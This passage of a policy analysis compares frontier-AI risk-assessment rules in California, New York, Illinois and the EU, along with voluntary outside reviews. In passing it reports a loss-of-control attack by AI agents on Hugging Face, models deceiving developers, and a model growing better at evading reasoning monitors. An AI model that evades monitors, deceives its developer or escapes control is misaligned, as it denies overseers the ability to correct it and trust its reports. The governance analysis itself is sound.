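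One clause of the law could apply to some bad assessments. It bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were also "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that honestly calls its model safe without a reasonable basis might therefore still break the law. How often that happens will depend on what courts consider reasonable.

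SB 53 does little to stop a developer from moving a threshold. After a material change to its framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could apparently raise a threshold after a worrying test, release the model, and publish its justification up to a month later. If the law had applied to xAI in the summer of 2025, releasing Grok 4 without a system card would probably have violated it, but dropping the cyberattack thresholds would at most have required a written reason.

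The law is stricter about baselines, though only for dangerous information. Such information doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if people could find it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't claim this exemption by showing that a competitor's chatbot would give the same answer. But the law doesn't require developers to disclose which baseline their tests used.

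SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. An economist in Williams's position at the FDA, under pressure to change the numbers, could have used such a channel to report it. But the law may not protect an employee who merely thinks an assessment is shoddy, because that belief may not be reasonable cause to allege a danger or a violation.

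### Carrying out SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives summaries and incident reports, no power to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a summary. The law firm Akerman likewise thinks that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether a developer is following its framework.

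Carnegie mainly recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies early choices that will shape the results for years, such as how detailed frameworks must be and which companies the law should cover.

The recommendation on incidents addresses a gap in SB 53, which requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if this kills or injures somebody, causes a catastrophe (which can mean more than $1 billion in damage to property), or involves the model deceiving the developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. As far as is known, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could perhaps have argued that it had no duty to report the attack, although it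 was the largest known loss of control of AI agents.

Several of the guide's contributors have since changed jobs, as Carnegie discloses in its author list. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on it at Carnegie, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, the critic of impact assessments for general-purpose AI, served on the advisory group and now works at OpenAI. Companies, regulators and independent critics are all recruiting from the same small group of people, which may make each of them slower to criticise the others, though these moves don't show that the guide's advice is biased.

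### New York and the Illinois audit

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and need the state's agreement to submit the quarterly summaries on a different schedule.

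The larger difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this office can write regulations, including extra requirements for reporting and publication, so it might be able to require developers to state their baselines without a new law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

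Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start in 2028. Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to have a framework also begins in 2028.

Each large developer will then have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor then reports any important departures from the law's requirements, assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends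 improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It must also send a redacted copy to the state, so officials may not see everything the auditor found.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its framework but doesn't assess the framework's quality. If such an audit had covered OpenAI's unpublished tiers, it could have shown whether OpenAI had assigned them privately. But the auditor could hardly have called it a breach if OpenAI had assigned none, because OpenAI had promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". A vague framework is easier to comply with, so the audit could even encourage developers to write vague ones. The Illinois bill sets the same fines as New York's, and they also apply to a developer that skips the audit.

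Even this limited check was hard to pass into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that California legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York dropped a similar requirement from the first version of its bill after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

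A federal law might replace all three state laws. OpenAI has proposed putting the state laws into federal law, overriding the states, and strengthening the federal testing centre, CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would also apply the three states' approach nationally.

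A different bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of the states. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that an auditor would certify whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. For "very large" developers, a licensed verifier would judge whether their safety practices were adequate. That is much closer to what Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee does, because the verifier could find fault with an assessment even if the developer had followed its own framework.

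### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer still writes the assessment, but a regulator can investigate it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

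For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, 3% is $1.2 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the same company takes in about every 13 minutes. If OpenAI broke SB 53 three times, as the Midas Project claims, the fines could total up to $3 million. New York's maximum for three violations would be $7 million. Bad publicity and private lawsuits would probably worry a company of that size more than these fines. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack seeks some of OpenAI's profits under public nuisance law.

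Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code calls for them to write a report on each model's risks before putting the model on the European market, and to give the report to the AI Office. According to a research memo, *AI Audits*, these reports include outside evaluations and outside security reviews. The Code also covers more kinds of harm than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation.

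Developers still partly set their own standard. Martino Lena points out that the Code calls for developers to justify the level of risk they accept but leaves them a lot of discretion over what an adequate justification is. She thinks many other choices go unnoticed because they look technical. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much less capable model. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 30, its score is 70% by the first method and 40% by the second.

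In her other example from Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway, and promised not to accept any further loss of monitorability. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors of its reasoning. Whether that counts as a further loss depends on how OpenAI measures monitorability, so the promise is hard to enforce without an agreed measure.

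Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers have to make such choices. Each developer would have to disclose what it chose at every point and why. This would be a weaker version of Circular A-4, which sets out how American agencies should do an analysis as well as what they should disclose. It could still be useful, because comparable answers would show which developers had made unusual choices.

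### Access that developers grant voluntarily

Some developers let outsiders see more than any law requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, as a METR team already does. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, can also order an outside review, which could matter if managers didn't want one. However, Martino Lena notes that Amodei made the commitment only days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain's AI Security Institute access beforehand. Such a commitment guarantees less when the company can decide which evaluators get access and to which models.

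The terms of METR's work at Anthropic differ from those the Illinois auditors will have.

| | METR at Anthropic | Auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to see evidence | Depends on Anthropic's consent | Guaranteed by law |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | Developer pays, whatever the result |
| Question | Is the risk argument sound? | Did the developer comply? |
| Publication | METR publishes, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Developer publishes a redacted copy |
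| If the developer refuses | No review | A fine |

METR asks a better question than Illinois does, but Illinois gives the auditor a legal right to the evidence. An arrangement that combined the two would be better than either alone.

Other developers offer less, or offer it less regularly. OpenAI, Google and Meta have each given METR access for particular studies, but xAI did not take part in METR's pilot. CSIS lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Meta, as having agreements for CAISI to evaluate their models before release. These agreements give CAISI access while the developer can still make changes, but the public may never learn what CAISI found or whether the developer changed anything.

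### The features side by side

| Feature | California | New York | Illinois | EU | Voluntary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review before release | No | No | No, the audit is annual | The AI Office gets a report but doesn't approve releases | For some models |
| Reviewer can send work back | No | No | No, the auditor only recommends | Partly, through corrective measures | No, though developers sometimes revise |
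| Common method | Ten topics, no shared method | Ten topics "in detail"; regulations could add more | The same ten topics | Shared steps, developers' own criteria | Varies by reviewer |
| Published evidence | Framework and summaries | Framework and summaries | Also a redacted audit report | Framework, perhaps summarised; more goes to the AI Office | Reviews, sometimes heavily redacted |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | None |
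| Later checks | Incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | The same, plus the annual audit | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | Occasional repeat reviews |

None of the three state laws requires a developer to compare its predictions with what happened. The states will publish yearly summaries of incidents, starting with California in 2027, but the summaries won't name the companies, so readers won't be able to tell from them whose assessments were wrong.

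Of these features, the evidence from RIAs is strongest for letting a reviewer send work back, which the state laws don't provide for. The evidence for asking specific questions is moderate, because the Department of Energy's analyses were good on what the law specified and poor on the rest. If developers do the same, their assessments will improve on thresholds and safeguards but stay thin on baselines and alternatives, which none of the ten topics includes. The evidence is also moderate for allowing enough time before a deadline, but the states don't guarantee any time.

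California's fines are mainly for a missing document, a misleading statement or a broken promise. They give a developer a reason to be careful about what it promises but not to analyse better, which weakens the case for them. The SEC, by contrast, improved after judges struck down one of its rules because the analysis was poor. Still, British departments neglected their legal duty to review old rules, which suggests that a duty without consequences achieves little. Publication isn't enough either, as the Mercatus scores showed.

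The case for outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection rests mostly on argument, and Ellig's statistical studies did not test them. METR's reviews provide some direct evidence for outside scrutiny, because Anthropic corrected an error about its own training when METR asked. But METR was judging Anthropic's argument, so this is weaker evidence for audits of compliance.

### Would review slow down releases?

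The existing state laws should cause little delay, because a developer can publish its assessment on release day and the Illinois audit isn't tied to any model. A reviewer with the power to send an assessment back would cause delay. OIRA normally has up to 90 days for a review, which is longer than the gap between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released models late in those markets or not at all. Companies can have several reasons for this, but it shows that they will hold a model back from a large market.

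A fixed delay is less harmful than it sounds. If every model waits 30 days for review, customers get each one 30 days later but still get as many models, provided the developer keeps working during the review and the reviewer can handle several models at once. The delay does more harm if a rival doesn't have to wait, which is a good argument for applying the same rule to everyone. A reviewer could also agree on the thresholds and test plan months in advance, leaving only the results to check before release. It could skip models clearly weaker than ones already reviewed. The case for waiting is strongest for models with downloadable weights.

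### Are there enough qualified reviewers?

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that AI auditors have no licensing, certification or generally accepted standards. This is a serious problem for Illinois, because an unqualified auditor could make a bad assessment look credible. But the state has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, and checking whether a developer kept its written promises takes less specialised skill than judging whether its model could help build a weapon.

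The number of qualified people can grow if there is money to pay them. The SEC hired many more economists, although it could draw on a large existing profession. Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering its law, which could fund expert staff. But frontier developers are hiring from the same small pool and can usually pay more. For a few years, having one competent public reviewer examine the riskiest models may be more realistic than having many auditors examine everything.

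### Evaluators' dependence on developers

METR needs permission to come back, which gives it a reason to be gentle. Illinois solves only part of this problem. Its auditors will have a legal right to the evidence, and their fee can't depend on the outcome, but the developer chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the next year's contract.

The state could choose the auditor, or assign one at random from an approved list, and still make the developer pay. The European Commission already avoids the problem when it runs its own evaluation, because the developer can't replace it. But the Commission may know less about a model than people who have spent weeks inside the company, so it would probably need outside specialists to help it use its powers. Hungary has proposed a similar arrangement, in which EU safety teams would work inside the labs.

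### Models that change faster than the review

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, an annual audit would cover some models only after a successor had replaced them. Bailey's argument for transparency over detailed rules starts from the same rapid turnover, and a framework does outlast any one model.

An annual audit can still be useful if it examines how a developer makes decisions. Suppose a developer released six models in a year and set the launch dates for two of them before testing was finished. An auditor with access to dated messages could find that pattern even if all six models were obsolete, and could recommend changes before the seventh release. The Illinois law gives auditors access only to what they reasonably need to check compliance, so whether they can see such messages may depend on what the developer's framework promised about release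 decisions.

An annual check is too slow for the risk from a particular model. California's 15-day limit for incident reports and the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois better suit the pace of releases, but they apply only after something has gone wrong. For a faster routine check, developers could repeat a small set of important tests whenever they substantially change a model. All three states already require a new report at that point, though it may contain only summaries of whatever tests the developer chose to run.
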